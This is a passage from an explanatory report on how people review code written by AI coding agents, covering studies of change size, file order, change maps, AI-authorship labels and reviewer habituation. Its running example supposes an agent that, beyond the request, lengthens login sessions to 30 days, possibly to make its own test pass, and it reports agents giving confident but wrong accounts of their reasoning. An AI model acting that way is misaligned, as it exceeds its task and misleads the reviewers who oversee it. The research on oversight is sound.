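| Large, new search feature | 233 | 26.9 min | 520 | 35% |

The planted defects varied in difficulty, so the researchers also compared one kind of mistake across changes. In the small change, the code passed two values to another part of the program in the wrong order, and 76% of participants noticed. One of the large changes contained the same kind of mistake in two places, and participants caught each of them only 32% to 40% of the time. Tiredness is probably not the main reason for the difference. Although everyone reviewed the small change first, they did about as well on these mistakes in their second large review as in their first.

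Baum and colleagues couldn't tell whether large changes overload people or people just put less effort into each line. Participants spent about 16 seconds per line on the small change but 3 to 7 on the large ones, and those who spent longer on their reviews found more defects. A team that wants careful review of a large change may therefore need to allow much more time for it, as well as asking people to concentrate.

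Rules about how many lines a reviewer should read per hour were used mostly in formal inspections, which were far more regulated than today's pull request reviews. This experiment gives little reason to revive them. Participants went through the reorganized code more than twice as fast as the new search feature, yet found 35% of the defects in each. Much of the reorganized code had only been moved, and a single speed limit would apply equally to moved code and new logic.

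Reviewers' memory also matters for some defects. Forty-five participants took a test in which they had to remember letters while doing arithmetic. Those with higher scores tended to find more of the defects that require combining code from different places, but no more of the others. The session line is visible in one place, so a good memory shouldn't help much. It would help more if the agent had written `session_length = reset_window` in the settings file and set `reset_window` to 30 days in the file that creates the links, because a reviewer would have to remember the value from one file while reading the other.

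Checklists may help by reducing how much a reviewer has to keep in mind. Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, describes a University of Zurich study that found checklists can make the search for errors more efficient. A checklist item about whether the change affects logins would at least give the reviewer a reason to look for the session line.

The changes used in these experiments were all smaller than some that agents produce. A typical agent-built pull request at Bashi AI had 922 changed lines, nearly twice as many as the largest change in the experiments.

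### Does it help to split a change by purpose?

The obvious remedy for a large change with several purposes is to split it, so that a reviewer can consider each purpose separately. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) tested this with 28 developers and students, who reviewed changes to a small arcade game. Half received a single pull request that combined new behavior for an enemy with a reorganization of related code, and the other half received the same changes as two pull requests. The changes came to about 100 lines and contained three planted defects.

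| Result for 14 reviewers | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Planted defects found, of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Median review time | 14 min | 13 min |

Splitting the change didn't help people find defects, but it did reduce false alarms, where a reviewer reports a problem that isn't one. The difference in suggestions could be due to chance. With only 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

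This doesn't contradict the finding about size, because people who received two pull requests still had the same 100 lines to read, and 100 lines is a fairly small amount. Dividing 900 lines among several reviewers or across several days might help for reasons this experiment couldn't test.

Splitting might help more with the session line than with the defects in the arcade game, because a reviewer could hardly miss the line if it were the only change in a pull request. But someone first has to recognize that lengthening the session is a separate change. If the agent had done it to get its own test of the reset page to pass, it would probably have left the line in with everything else. The developer could ask the agent to put anything outside the original request in a separate pull request, but that works only if the agent correctly identifies those changes.

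### Would another order be better?

*On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review*, which Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli wrote before their experiment, proposes that a tool should keep related pieces of a change together, show information before the reviewer needs it, and use rules that the reviewer can understand. They tested this theory in the experiment's two large reviews by giving the same people a good order in one and a bad order in the other.

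The results were inconclusive. Among the 18 people who compared orders that kept each file in one piece, the median was 8.7 defects found per hour with the good order and 5.5 with the bad one, but the difference could be due to chance. When the tool could also mix pieces from different files, the good order had a higher median but a slightly lower average. More participants thought the badly ordered change was the more complicated one (26, against 13 who thought the opposite), but their impressions don't show that order affected what they found.

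In *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) tried another arrangement with 93 participants, in which reviewers read the tests before the code being tested. According to Bouraffa and colleagues, those who started with the tests found more of the defects in the tests and the same proportion of the defects in the rest of the code. So starting with the tests seems to have some benefit and little downside, though it wouldn't have made anyone more likely to find the session line.

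When Fregnan and colleagues moved the missing `break` to the front, the wrong discount ended up at the back, because reordering can't put every file first. A new order therefore helps most if the tool can predict where the serious defects are, and the simplest predictions would fail in the password-reset example. Sorting files by the size of their changes would put the settings file last, because only one line in it changed. Sorting by similarity to the pull request's description would probably also put it last, because the description is about resetting passwords. Reviewers sometimes choose to follow either order, and both seem sensible for ordinary defects. But to find changes that nobody asked for, it might be better to start with the files least related to the description, although none of these studies tested that order.

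### A map of what changed

In a line-by-line diff, it is easier to see that a value has changed than to see that two parts of a program now depend on each other. Rasoi (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a tool that draws the program as boxes joined by arrows. After an agent changes the code, Rasoi highlights the boxes and arrows that the agent added, modified or removed. The developer can start with the whole system and zoom in on smaller components.

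Twelve developers used Rasoi for a week on their own projects, and it helped some of them catch problems. One had asked an agent to make an Android app more robust. The map's summary showed that something had been removed, and the developer found that the agent had deleted a sound that warned users. Another had asked an agent to divide a program into modules, but the map showed no new boxes. This made the developer suspicious before running the code, which the agent had broken.

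These examples show how a map can help reviewers. In an ordinary diff, a deleted sound might be a few red lines among hundreds, and the missing modules would have been even harder to notice because a diff doesn't mark what an agent failed to add. But the study had no comparison group and no planted defects, so we don't know how many problems the developers missed, or whether they would have caught these two anyway by reading the diff or testing the program.

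Rasoi gives the developer's coding agent rules for describing the program, then draws the map from that description. If the agent leaves something out, the developer may not be able to tell from the map. Rasoi also shows only the main modules and explicit connections, to keep the map readable.

Changing the session line from 30 minutes to 30 days adds no component or connection, so the map might look the same as before. But if the map showed the login system as modified, the developer might well ask why a password-reset link had affected it. That would give them a reason to open the sixth file, which an alphabetical list doesn't. They would still need the diff to find out what had changed.

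### A map with a comparison group

In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test of a similar idea. Their editor shows a graph of the project beside the chat, with up to eight modules described by what they do instead of by file name. It marks the modules an agent is working on and the ones the agent has changed. The researchers randomly assigned eight developers to use the graph and eight to use the same editor without it. Everyone had 15 minutes for each of three tasks that built on each other, and then took a test on how the project worked.

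On the main part of the test, which covered the features participants had just built, the median score was 6.0 out of 16 with the graph and 5.5 without it. The study had too few participants to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction. Both groups earned only about a third of the points, even though everyone's code had passed every automated test in all three tasks. Developers can evidently deliver working features with an agent without understanding them well.

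The graph may have changed what people understood. Participants who used it tended to do better on questions about how components relate (a median of 7.5 out of 18, versus 4.0) and worse on questions about the exact location of something in the code (0.5 out of 5, versus 2.0). Either difference could be due to chance. Participants could also look at their version of the editor during the test, so the graph group may have read some of the relationships off the screen.

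A trade like that would matter for review. A reviewer who knows that the login system affects every page may see at once why a 30-day session is a bad idea, but still has to find the line that sets it. The graph users seemed to recognize this, because they mentioned wanting diffs and tests of their own when they talked about checking whether the code was correct.

The graph also didn't make people check everything. It identified the modules affected by a change 19 times, and in 9 of those cases the participant looked into an affected part of the graph before sending the next request. Participants may have checked some of the other changes in the code or the chat, but all eight graph users said they accepted at least some changes without really checking them. The researchers had supplied the automated tests, and participants could see them passing, so they had little pressure to look further.

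### Feeling confident and finding defects

Ten of the 12 Rasoi users said the tool made them more confident in their own understanding of the code, while only two said it made them trust the agent more. Sahni and colleagues consider this the right kind of result, since the tool is meant to support people's own judgment. It does seem better than persuading people to trust the agent. But confidence in one's own review can be misplaced. Most participants in the file-order experiment were sure that a file's position hadn't affected them, and as a group they were probably wrong.

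A developer who is more confident that they understand how the parts of a program fit together may question a change they would otherwise have let through, or they may stop reviewing sooner. For example, if the map of the password-reset change highlights only the new page, the email and the one-time links, the developer could reasonably conclude that the agent had stayed within the request and approve the change without opening the settings file.

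## Do reviewers judge code differently when they are told a machine wrote it?

Reviewers sometimes judge code differently when told a machine wrote it, but the effect has been inconsistent across experiments, and nobody has shown that labelling a pull request helps reviewers find more defects. In one 2026 experiment, practitioners spent up to 60% longer looking at code with an AI label. In another, Microsoft engineers rated code about the same whether or not its author had disclosed using AI. Neither experiment measured how well people found defects. Both also tested only the effect of being told that AI was involved, which is narrower than automation bias.

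### Errors of omission and commission

Much of the early research on automation bias comes from aviation. For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some students also had a computer aid that watched the gauges and told them when to act. The aid was usually right, but the researchers made it fail at certain points. When it failed to report an event, students who had it missed about 41% of those events, compared with about 3% for students without it. Psychologists call these misses errors of omission. They also describe errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, and students did this about 65% of the time when the aid recommended the wrong action, although the gauges contradicted it.

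Either error could lead a reviewer to approve the session line. A reviewer who stops checking once all the tests pass makes an error of omission, because no test checks session length. If the agent wrote in its description that the reset link needs 30-day sessions, a reviewer who believed this without checking would make an error of commission.

A label that says "written by AI" neither recommends accepting the session line nor suggests that anything has checked it. Label experiments ask whether knowing where code came from changes how people read and judge it. A reviewer could distrust everything an agent writes and still assume the settings file is fine because the tests pass. So if a label has no effect, that isn't evidence against automation bias. (An AI reviewer's comments, which can steer attention toward particular lines, are closer to the flight aid.)

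One label experiment comes fairly close to testing for errors of commission. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed code revision. The revision was correct for some participants and wrong for others, and it was labelled as written by either a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was more complex. This suggests that a team worried about bad approvals might gain more from simpler changes than from labels, though it doesn't prove that labels make no difference.

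### Looking longer at labelled code

The most detailed evidence on how people read labelled code comes from *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), an eye-tracking experiment with 32 software practitioners from 20 organizations. Participants reviewed four short Python files. The original code predated the release of ChatGPT and Copilot, so people had written it. The researchers told some participants that a fictional AI tool had written seven passages in the files. Other participants saw the same passages without a label, so any systematic difference should come from the label and not the code.

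Participants looked at labelled passages for longer. For one 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. For a six-line passage with nested conditions, it added about 5 seconds to the usual 15. The label made little difference for very short, simple code.

Khojah and colleagues also measured how far the eye jumped from one resting point to the next. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming. The label didn't detectably change the length of the jumps, so they conclude that people spent more time on labelled code but didn't review it more thoroughly. That conclusion seems too strong, because someone who reads a function line by line twice spends twice as long on it without changing the length of the jumps, and the second reading may well make the review more thorough.

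It's also unclear how much of the extra time was due to the word "AI". The label was a highlighted block that contained the prompt supposedly given to the tool, and 14 participants said they used the prompt in their review. Some looked back and forth between the prompt and the code to check that they matched. A highlighted note with a human author's instructions might have held their attention just as well.

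We don't know whether the extra seconds helped reviewers find faults. The researchers planted faults in the files to make the reviews realistic, but they didn't score who found them and told participants that they wouldn't assess performance.

In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 participants said they had applied the same criteria to all the code. One recalled, "Pretty soon, I just decided that it's all code". The other 12 said they had looked for different things depending on the label. Those who trusted AI more tended to check the labelled code's style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the code's logic.

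An earlier experiment, *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong and colleagues, 2020), tracked people's eyes as they reviewed patches (small code changes) labelled with different sources. Khojah and colleagues report that reviewers' gaze shifted from the code to the tests when a patch was labelled as machine-written. That could be sensible when the author can't answer questions, but in the password-reset change it would draw attention away from the settings file and toward tests that don't check session length.

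### Does knowing the source help people fix bugs?

The best evidence that telling reviewers a machine wrote the code can change how they judge it comes from a repair task in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 28 people from a university three Java projects in which Copilot had filled in missing parts. They had deliberately written prompts that led Copilot to make mistakes, and they tracked 12 of those mistakes. They told half the participants that Copilot had written the code and told the other half nothing about its source.

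Participants who were told that an AI wrote the code fixed 57.7% of the bugs (about seven of 12), compared with 44.6% (about five) for those who weren't told. The informed group also searched more and reported a heavier mental workload. Of the 14 people who weren't told, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realized an AI wrote the code. So a label may at least give people information they wouldn't work out for themselves.

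The result is encouraging but tentative. If the information had no effect, a difference this large would still arise by chance about 4% of the time, and the researchers compared many other behaviors too, which makes a chance finding more likely. Participants also knew they were supposed to check and repair the code, and they had written instructions describing what it should do. A person reviewing the password-reset change hasn't been told that anything is wrong, and the request doesn't specify how long sessions should last.

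### A sentence about AI and a job title

The Microsoft experiment was much larger, but it measured opinions. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 of the company's software engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code, for a total of 1,788 reviews. The supposed authors were two junior engineers and two principal engineers, a much higher rank. At each rank, the description of one author's change said "AI was used to assist with code generation", and the other's said that no AI was used. The researchers randomly matched the supposed authors to the code for each participant.

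After each review, participants rated the code and its author. Disclosing AI use lowered the author's competence rating by 0.03 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings are spread). This could easily be chance, since the data are consistent with anything from a drop of 0.13 to a rise of 0.06. Being senior raised the competence rating by 0.18, enough to move an average author to about the 57th percentile. It also raised ratings of the code, although the code was the same.

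Some participants may never have noticed the sentence about AI, and the researchers didn't ask them afterwards whether they had. Among the reviews with optional written feedback, 28 of 238 mentioned AI when the author had disclosed using it, compared with 7 of 236 when the author hadn't used it. At least some participants therefore noticed the sentence, but it's unclear how many.

If only half of the participants noticed the sentence, and it had no effect on the rest, the effect on those who noticed would be about twice the measured one, and could plausibly be a drop of up to about 0.26. An earlier study at a Chinese company found a slightly larger penalty, equivalent to about 0.28 on the same scale. If only a third noticed, the experiment couldn't rule out a penalty of that size.

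The comparison with seniority isn't quite fair either, because the author's name, photo and job title stayed at the top of the page, while the AI disclosure was one sentence in the change's description. The disclosure might have had less effect because it was less prominent, even if participants cared equally about seniority and AI authorship.

The experiment also can't tell us whether either label affected people's ability to find bugs. Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but the researchers analyzed the number of comments, not which bugs the comments identified. Neither label detectably changed that number. (Some participants initially left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so the researchers began requiring at least one.)

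The effect of a developer's seniority may depend on who is reviewing. In *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), 37 students reviewed patches attributed to either a senior or a junior developer. The label changed where the students looked, but the researchers detected no change in their performance or decisions. Butler and colleagues suggest that professionals are more used to treating rank as a sign of expertise. They may be right, but an experiment with 37 people could also have missed an effect as small as the one at Microsoft.

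### Does familiarity with AI remove the penalty?

Earlier studies had found that people judge machine-written or AI-assisted work more harshly. In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (2020), Huang, Leach and colleagues attributed pull requests to a man, a woman or a machine, and participants accepted fewer of those attributed to a machine. The supposed machine was an automatic repair tool that worked without a person, so the result is better evidence of distrust of automation than of how reviewers judge colleagues who use AI.

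The Chinese company study, by Gai, Hou and Tu (2025), is closer to the Microsoft experiment. As Butler and colleagues summarize it, reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. The penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves (0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.02 among those who had). At Microsoft, 97.8% of participants used AI to generate code at least occasionally, so Butler and colleagues suggest that the penalty may disappear once AI use is normal.

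This fits both results, but it can't be tested directly with the Microsoft data. Only about ten of the 447 participants never used AI to generate code, too few to compare with the rest. The reviewers at the Chinese company may have avoided AI because they already thought poorly of it, in which case using it wouldn't necessarily change their minds. The two companies presumably also differ in many other ways.

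A survey from October 2026 suggests that familiarity doesn't remove distrust of code written mainly by AI. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about pull requests by people and by AI. Most were quite familiar with AI pull requests, and 78.2% had reviewed at least ten. Still, 64.9% reported lower initial trust in them, and many said they would be stricter before approving one.

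| Respondents' answer | For a person's pull request | For an AI's pull request |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reasoning through critical cases themselves would be sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| They would block approval if uncertainty remained | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Unclear ownership would be a reason to pause the review | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents described what they would do, and someone who says they would block an uncertain change may be less strict when they have a queue of twelve pull requests. They also saw the question about people's pull requests first, with the AI version on the same page, which may have encouraged them to answer the two differently.

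But even if we take the survey at face value, it doesn't contradict the Microsoft experiment. At Microsoft, the author was a colleague who had used AI as a tool and remained responsible for the result. The survey asked about pull requests written largely by AI, where it may be unclear whether anyone understands the code. Using AI every day may stop developers from thinking less of colleagues who do the same, without making them trust code written by an agent.

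### Friendlier comments on more repetitive code

In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of reviewers' attitudes in 3,858 pull requests by agents and people. All came from Python projects with more than 500 stars in the AIDev dataset. A language model labeled human reviewers' comments as neutral or as one of six emotions. Most comments on both groups' pull requests were neutral. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often labeled neutral, joyful or sad, and less often angry, disgusted, fearful or surprised, than comments on people's. The researchers report no test of whether chance could explain these differences.

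They also found that agents' code was more repetitive than people's across 617 pull requests from one project, crewAI. For each pull request, they compared every new function with the functions already in the project and kept the highest similarity score. These scores averaged 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. In the password-reset example, the agent might write its own function for sending email when the website already has one.

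The researchers suggest that agents' code looks plausible enough to make reviewers less vigilant. A GitHub guide, *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*, goes further and claims that, according to this research, reviewers "actually feel better about approving it". But the study measured the tone of comments, not how reviewers felt about approving or whether they approved. It has no evidence about reviewers who approved without commenting.

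The difference in tone also has less worrying explanations. Duma and colleagues found that many human comments on agents' pull requests are instructions to an AI agent. An instruction to change the session length back to 30 minutes would probably be classified as neutral, even though the reviewer had found a serious problem. People may also not bother to get angry at a bot. A model trained on general English could also easily misclassify technical comments.

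Reviewers may not have noticed the repetition, so the study doesn't show that they didn't mind it. A diff shows the agent's new email function but not the old one elsewhere in the project, so a reviewer who doesn't know the code well may have no reason to suspect a duplicate. GitHub advises searching for an existing equivalent whenever an agent adds a helper function, and this therefore seems more useful than trying to be less friendly.

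### What could a label do for the password-reset change?

If the whole pull request were labeled as agent-written, the reviewer might spend more time on it or ask whether the invoker had read it, and either could help. But the label would apply equally to all 240 lines and wouldn't point to the session line. In the eye-tracking experiment, labeling made the least difference for very short, simple code, and the session change is a single line.

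Labels on individual passages would give reviewers more information than one label on a whole pull request, especially if a person had rewritten some of the agent's work. The book *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that one pull request can mix generated code, generated tests and later human repairs. A single label hides that mixture. The book also warns that a label does not verify the code, and that reviewers may stop noticing labels if nearly every change carries one. That is a real risk at a company like Microsoft, where most engineers already use AI. Approval rates have also been rising among people who repeatedly review agents' code.

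The original request may be more useful to the reviewer than the word "AI". If the tool showed "Add a password-reset link" beside every change, a reviewer reading the settings file could see that the request didn't mention session length. Several participants in the eye-tracking experiment compared the prompt with the code in this way. They still had to read the code, and a long conversation with an agent would be harder to show than a one-line prompt.

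A label could also show what a person has checked. Rahman and colleagues recommend that review tools distinguish an agent's claims from evidence that a person has validated. In the password-reset example, the developer might mark the first five files as read and the sixth as unopened. A colleague with a few minutes would then have a good reason to start with the settings file.

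## Do reviewers become less careful as they gain experience with agents?

People who keep reviewing agents' pull requests approve more readily over time and write fewer comments, but nobody has shown that they miss more defects. The main evidence is *Habituation at the Gate*, a June 2026 study of 400 reviewers on GitHub, which argues that the pattern fits habituation better than justified trust. That may be right, but better code or a heavier workload could also produce it, and some of the pattern may come from how the study counted reviews.

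### What changed between the first reviews and the last

The study uses reviews up to July 2025 from the AIDev dataset. It includes only people who had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, which gives 11,429 reviews, with a median of 17 per person. It compares the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and 20% stayed the same.

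The study also reports a 14.5-point rise, from 27.9% approvals in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last. Both figures describe the same trend in the same reviews, but the 6.7-point difference between halves is smaller because each half includes reviews from the middle of a person's history. If approvals had risen in a straight line, a 14.5-point rise between the end tenths would mean a difference of about 8 points between the halves. The 6.7-point figure is safer to quote because a tenth can contain very few reviews (fewer than two for someone with 17).

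Reviewers can have an approval rate of 30% without rejecting the other 70%, because GitHub lets them approve, request changes or just comment, and most of these reviews were just comments. One pull request can also go through several reviews. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found an average of 3.6 human reviews per Copilot pull request in the same dataset. If a reviewer comments twice on the password-reset change and approves it the third time, their approval rate is 33%, although they approved the only pull request they reviewed. If the agent had needed only one round of corrections, the rate would have been 50%.

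This way of counting could create part of the rise by itself. Suppose someone reviews five pull requests, one after another, and each time comments twice and then approves. Their first seven reviews include two approvals (29%) and their last eight include three (38%), though their habits never changed. The distortion is probably smaller in practice, because the two halves would match with six pull requests and people often have several open at once. But some of it may remain, because a person's history starts with a first look at a change and often ends with an approval. The rise was also largest for Copilot (9.1 points), whose pull requests get the most reviews each, and only 1.8 points for Codex, whose pull requests typically get one or two. This difference fits the counting explanation, although people may also have come to trust the two products differently.

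### Do fewer comments mean less reading?

Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review than before, while those whose approval rate barely changed wrote about as many. *Habituation at the Gate* interprets this link as a sign of declining effort, arguing that reviewers who had merely learned to trust agents would approve more often but inspect the code just as closely.

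However, people often comment on a line because something is wrong with it. If agents' code gets better, a reviewer who still reads every line will approve more and comment less. We would therefore expect more approvals to go with fewer comments even if reviewers' trust in agents were justified.

Reviewers may also have had less need to comment. In the repositories where Duma and colleagues compared agents' and people's pull requests, AI reviewers wrote 72% of the comments on agents' changes. If an AI reviewer has already flagged a problem, a person has little reason to repeat it. In a more recent survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of developers said their reviews had shifted toward higher-level concerns, such as design and intent. Asking whether a site needs a reset link could take more thought than writing five comments about variable names. Bodkin and colleagues found fewer comments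 per line even on changes with no detected AI use, so the decline isn't limited to agents' code.

None of this shows that reviewers still read as much of the code. A reviewer who once would have opened all six files in the password-reset change, but now opens only three, would probably also leave fewer comments.

### Reflexive approval, justified trust or too much work?

A reviewer who has seen forty harmless changes may approve the forty-first without properly checking it. But those forty changes are evidence that the agent does good work, so approving more readily could be sensible. Or the reviewer may be as wary as ever but have too many pull requests to get through. The study's controls help a little to distinguish these explanations.

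The researchers first controlled for calendar time, because approvals could have risen simply because agents improved during 2025. They fitted a separate statistical model for each of 343 reviewers and found that approval rose with experience for 65% of them, but with the date for only 46%. They conclude that experience drives the trend. But each reviewer's experience increases over time, so the model can separate experience from date only when a reviewer's pace varies, and many of these reviewers had fewer than 20 reviews. Even if experience does drive the trend, it could reflect justified trust rather than less care, because people learn what an agent is good at by reviewing its work.

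Agents' pull requests didn't get smaller over the period, so size can't explain the extra approvals. But size is a poor measure of difficulty, since 240 lines of documentation are easier to approve than 240 lines that handle passwords. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) sorted 7,156 pull requests from the same dataset by type of task. Projects merged documentation more often than new features. Devin's and Copilot's work shifted toward features over time, so their tasks, at least, don't seem to have become easier.

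The most useful control was a set of 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests in the same repositories. Between January and June 2025, the approval rate for human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% to 29.1%, while the rate for agent-written ones rose from 30.7% to about 39%. So reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything. This is also some evidence against the workload explanation, because overloaded reviewers should also be tempted to rush through colleagues' code, unless they save time mainly on agents' routine changes.

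But the comparison mixes different people and different agents. Only 26 reviewers had enough reviews of agents' code in both periods for the researchers to track individually. In the data that Pinna and colleagues analyzed, Codex, Copilot and Cursor first appear in May 2025, so the January figure probably covers only Devin. If developers gave their easier tasks to agents, the changes they still wrote by hand would also have become harder to approve.

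The best evidence about workload comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. During that period, management told them to double their output with AI. Compared with early 2025, pull requests roughly tripled but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments per month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment.

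That company's reviewers commented as often as before, but on a smaller share of the changes they reviewed. Something similar may have happened on GitHub, where the median time from opening a pull request to a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests that more pull requests were waiting for review.

### We don't know whether the code deserved approval

A higher approval rate is a problem only if reviewers are approving changes they shouldn't. *Habituation at the Gate* acknowledges that rising approval would be rational if agents' code had improved, but it does not measure whether the code did.

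Merge rates don't settle the question. Pinna and colleagues found that Devin's rose from about 60% to 80% over 32 weeks, while Copilot's and Codex's stayed flat. Reviewers influence what gets merged, so Devin's rise could mean better code or more lenient reviewers. Copilot is more puzzling, because its reviewers showed the largest rise in approvals. If they had become much more lenient, or its code much better, we would expect projects to merge more of it. (The two studies selected pull requests differently, so this is only a hint.)

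Tracking what happens to code after a merge would be better. Kraishan did this for 90 days and found that projects reverted 6.1% of Codex's changes, 12.5% of Copilot's and 14.5% of Devin's, compared with 11.5% of people's. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines in 182 projects and found that developers made bug fixes and other corrections to agents' lines at a 46% higher rate than to people's. This is less reassuring than the earlier comparison of Python projects, in which agents' merged changes were no more likely to introduce bugs. Agents' code also needed more maintenance in projects that merged more changes without review, though developers on those projects may be careless in other ways too.

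Neither study compared the changes a reviewer approved early with those the same reviewer approved later. If the later changes needed more fixes, and the agent's work hadn't become harder, that would be good evidence that the reviewer had become less careful.

### The language of the comments

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, September 2026) looked for signs of habituation in the wording of 10,104 inline comments. This follow-up again found rising approvals, but it isn't independent evidence because it uses the same 400 reviewers and 11,429 reviews as the first study, and two of its three authors worked on both.

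The new language analysis gives the habituation explanation little support. As reviewers gained experience, their comments didn't become less varied in vocabulary, more predictable, less specific about the code or less likely to contain a request. Average comment length was 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. When experienced reviewers did comment, they seem to have been about as specific as before, but the analysis can't detect a reviewer who stopped commenting because they stopped reading.

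Yu and colleagues also used a language model to represent each comment's meaning as a list of numbers. A person's later comments differed from their earlier ones more than randomly split groups of the same comments would, but different people changed in different ways. The researchers suggest monitoring this drift as a sign of habituation. However, drift alone doesn't show that someone became less careful, because a reviewer who moves from payment code to login code will also start writing different comments.

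The two papers also describe their comparison with human-written code differently. The first reports that approval of people's pull requests declined, while the second reports no directional change. This discrepancy is another reason not to rely much on the apparent decline.

### More reviews, but thinner ones

*Habituation at the Gate* measures what experienced reviewers do when they review, while the sharp fall in unreviewed merges between mid-2025 and early 2026 reflects the share of changes that get any human review. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, although *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* says the trends run in opposite directions.

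Suppose a project merges 100 agent pull requests in each of two periods. People review 50 in the first period and 88 in the second, once each. If the average number of comments per review falls from 1.01 to 0.79, the total number of comments still rises from about 50 to about 70. The project gets more human review overall, despite fewer comments per review.

The periods also barely overlap, since the habituation data end in July 2025, about two months after the Carnegie Mellon researchers' comparison of agents and people begins. Among repositories with agent pull requests, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. Many of the later reviews may therefore have come from people who were new to reviewing agents' code, and we don't know whether their approval rates rose with experience.

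### Rotation, audits and planted defects

*Habituation at the Gate* recommends but does not test three measures: rotating reviewers so that no one handles too many agent pull requests, taking a second look when someone approves a long run of them, and showing reviewers their own approval trends alongside later defects.

*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes the closest thing to a test of rotation, a trial at Meta that recommended less busy reviewers more often. The work became more evenly spread, and the time people spent on each change didn't shift detectably. The trial wasn't about agents, and the reported measures don't include defects found. Rotation could make reviewers less likely to find defects, because *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* describes familiarity with the code as one of the strongest predictors of finding them. A new reviewer might read the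 settings file more carefully but not know that sessions are supposed to last 30 minutes.

Auditing long runs of approvals would flag many careful reviewers. If 90% of pull requests deserve approval, a careful reviewer will approve any given ten in a row about 35% of the time. The audit is useful only if someone rereads the code to check whether the reviewer missed anything.

Planting known defects would measure care more directly than approval rates do. A team could occasionally add a defect like the session line to a pull request, prevent it from being merged, and record whether the reviewer noticed. If reviewers caught fewer defects as they gained experience, and the planted defects stayed equally hard to find, that would be evidence that they had become less careful. Like the experiments on file order and change size, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) used planted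 defects. It put eight in an AI's plan and data analysis and counted how many of its 20 participants raised each one. But none of these studies tested whether planting defects regularly keeps reviewers careful. Reviewers might pay more attention because any pull request could be a test, or they might only get annoyed because they already have too much to read.

Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing people's understanding instead. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help, and a failure would pause any release that depended on that work. They expect the prospect of an audit to make people check more closely, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more. Nobody has piloted these audits. They were designed for AI companies' own research and would be expensive for an ordinary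 software team, but a small team could borrow the idea by asking whoever approved the password-reset change why it touched the settings file.

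## Do plans, summaries, tests and AI reviews help people check code?

Plans, summaries, tests and AI reviews can help people check code, but each can also give them a reason to stop reading the code. Plans, summaries and tests often come from the same agent that wrote the code, so they may repeat its misunderstandings. A separate AI reviewer is a better check, and by July 2026 the best one caught 72% of the bugs in a large benchmark. It's less clear how much an AI review helps the person who reads it. In an experiment with 29 developers, those who started from an AI review reported no more of the planted problems than those who worked alone. However, the AI reviewer was GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models.

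### How experienced developers supervise agents

In 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, who described four kinds of oversight. Before giving an agent a task, they set limits and wrote standing instructions, such as a list of things it must never delete. They then worked out a plan with the agent, often dividing a large job into pieces they could test separately. While the agent worked, they could watch its log and interrupt. Afterwards they reviewed the result, and they talked about this kind of oversight most.

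Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all of them used agents at least weekly. The interviews are therefore better evidence of which habits exist than of how common they are.

The developers rarely watched the log, which may not have been very informative. One said that the agent's explanations of its own reasoning were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and that the wrong ones sounded as confident as the correct ones. Correcting an agent partway through could also fail, so another developer would stop it, rewrite the request and start again. For a small task, waiting for the result may be sensible.

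But waiting leaves most of the checking until the end, when there is the most to read. Developers found this hard because they hadn't written the code. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size. Corrections added to the work because an agent that fixes one problem may change something else, so the developer has to review everything again. In the password-reset example, the session line could appear in the third round of corrections, after the developer had read the settings file twice.

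### Four shortcuts and what they miss

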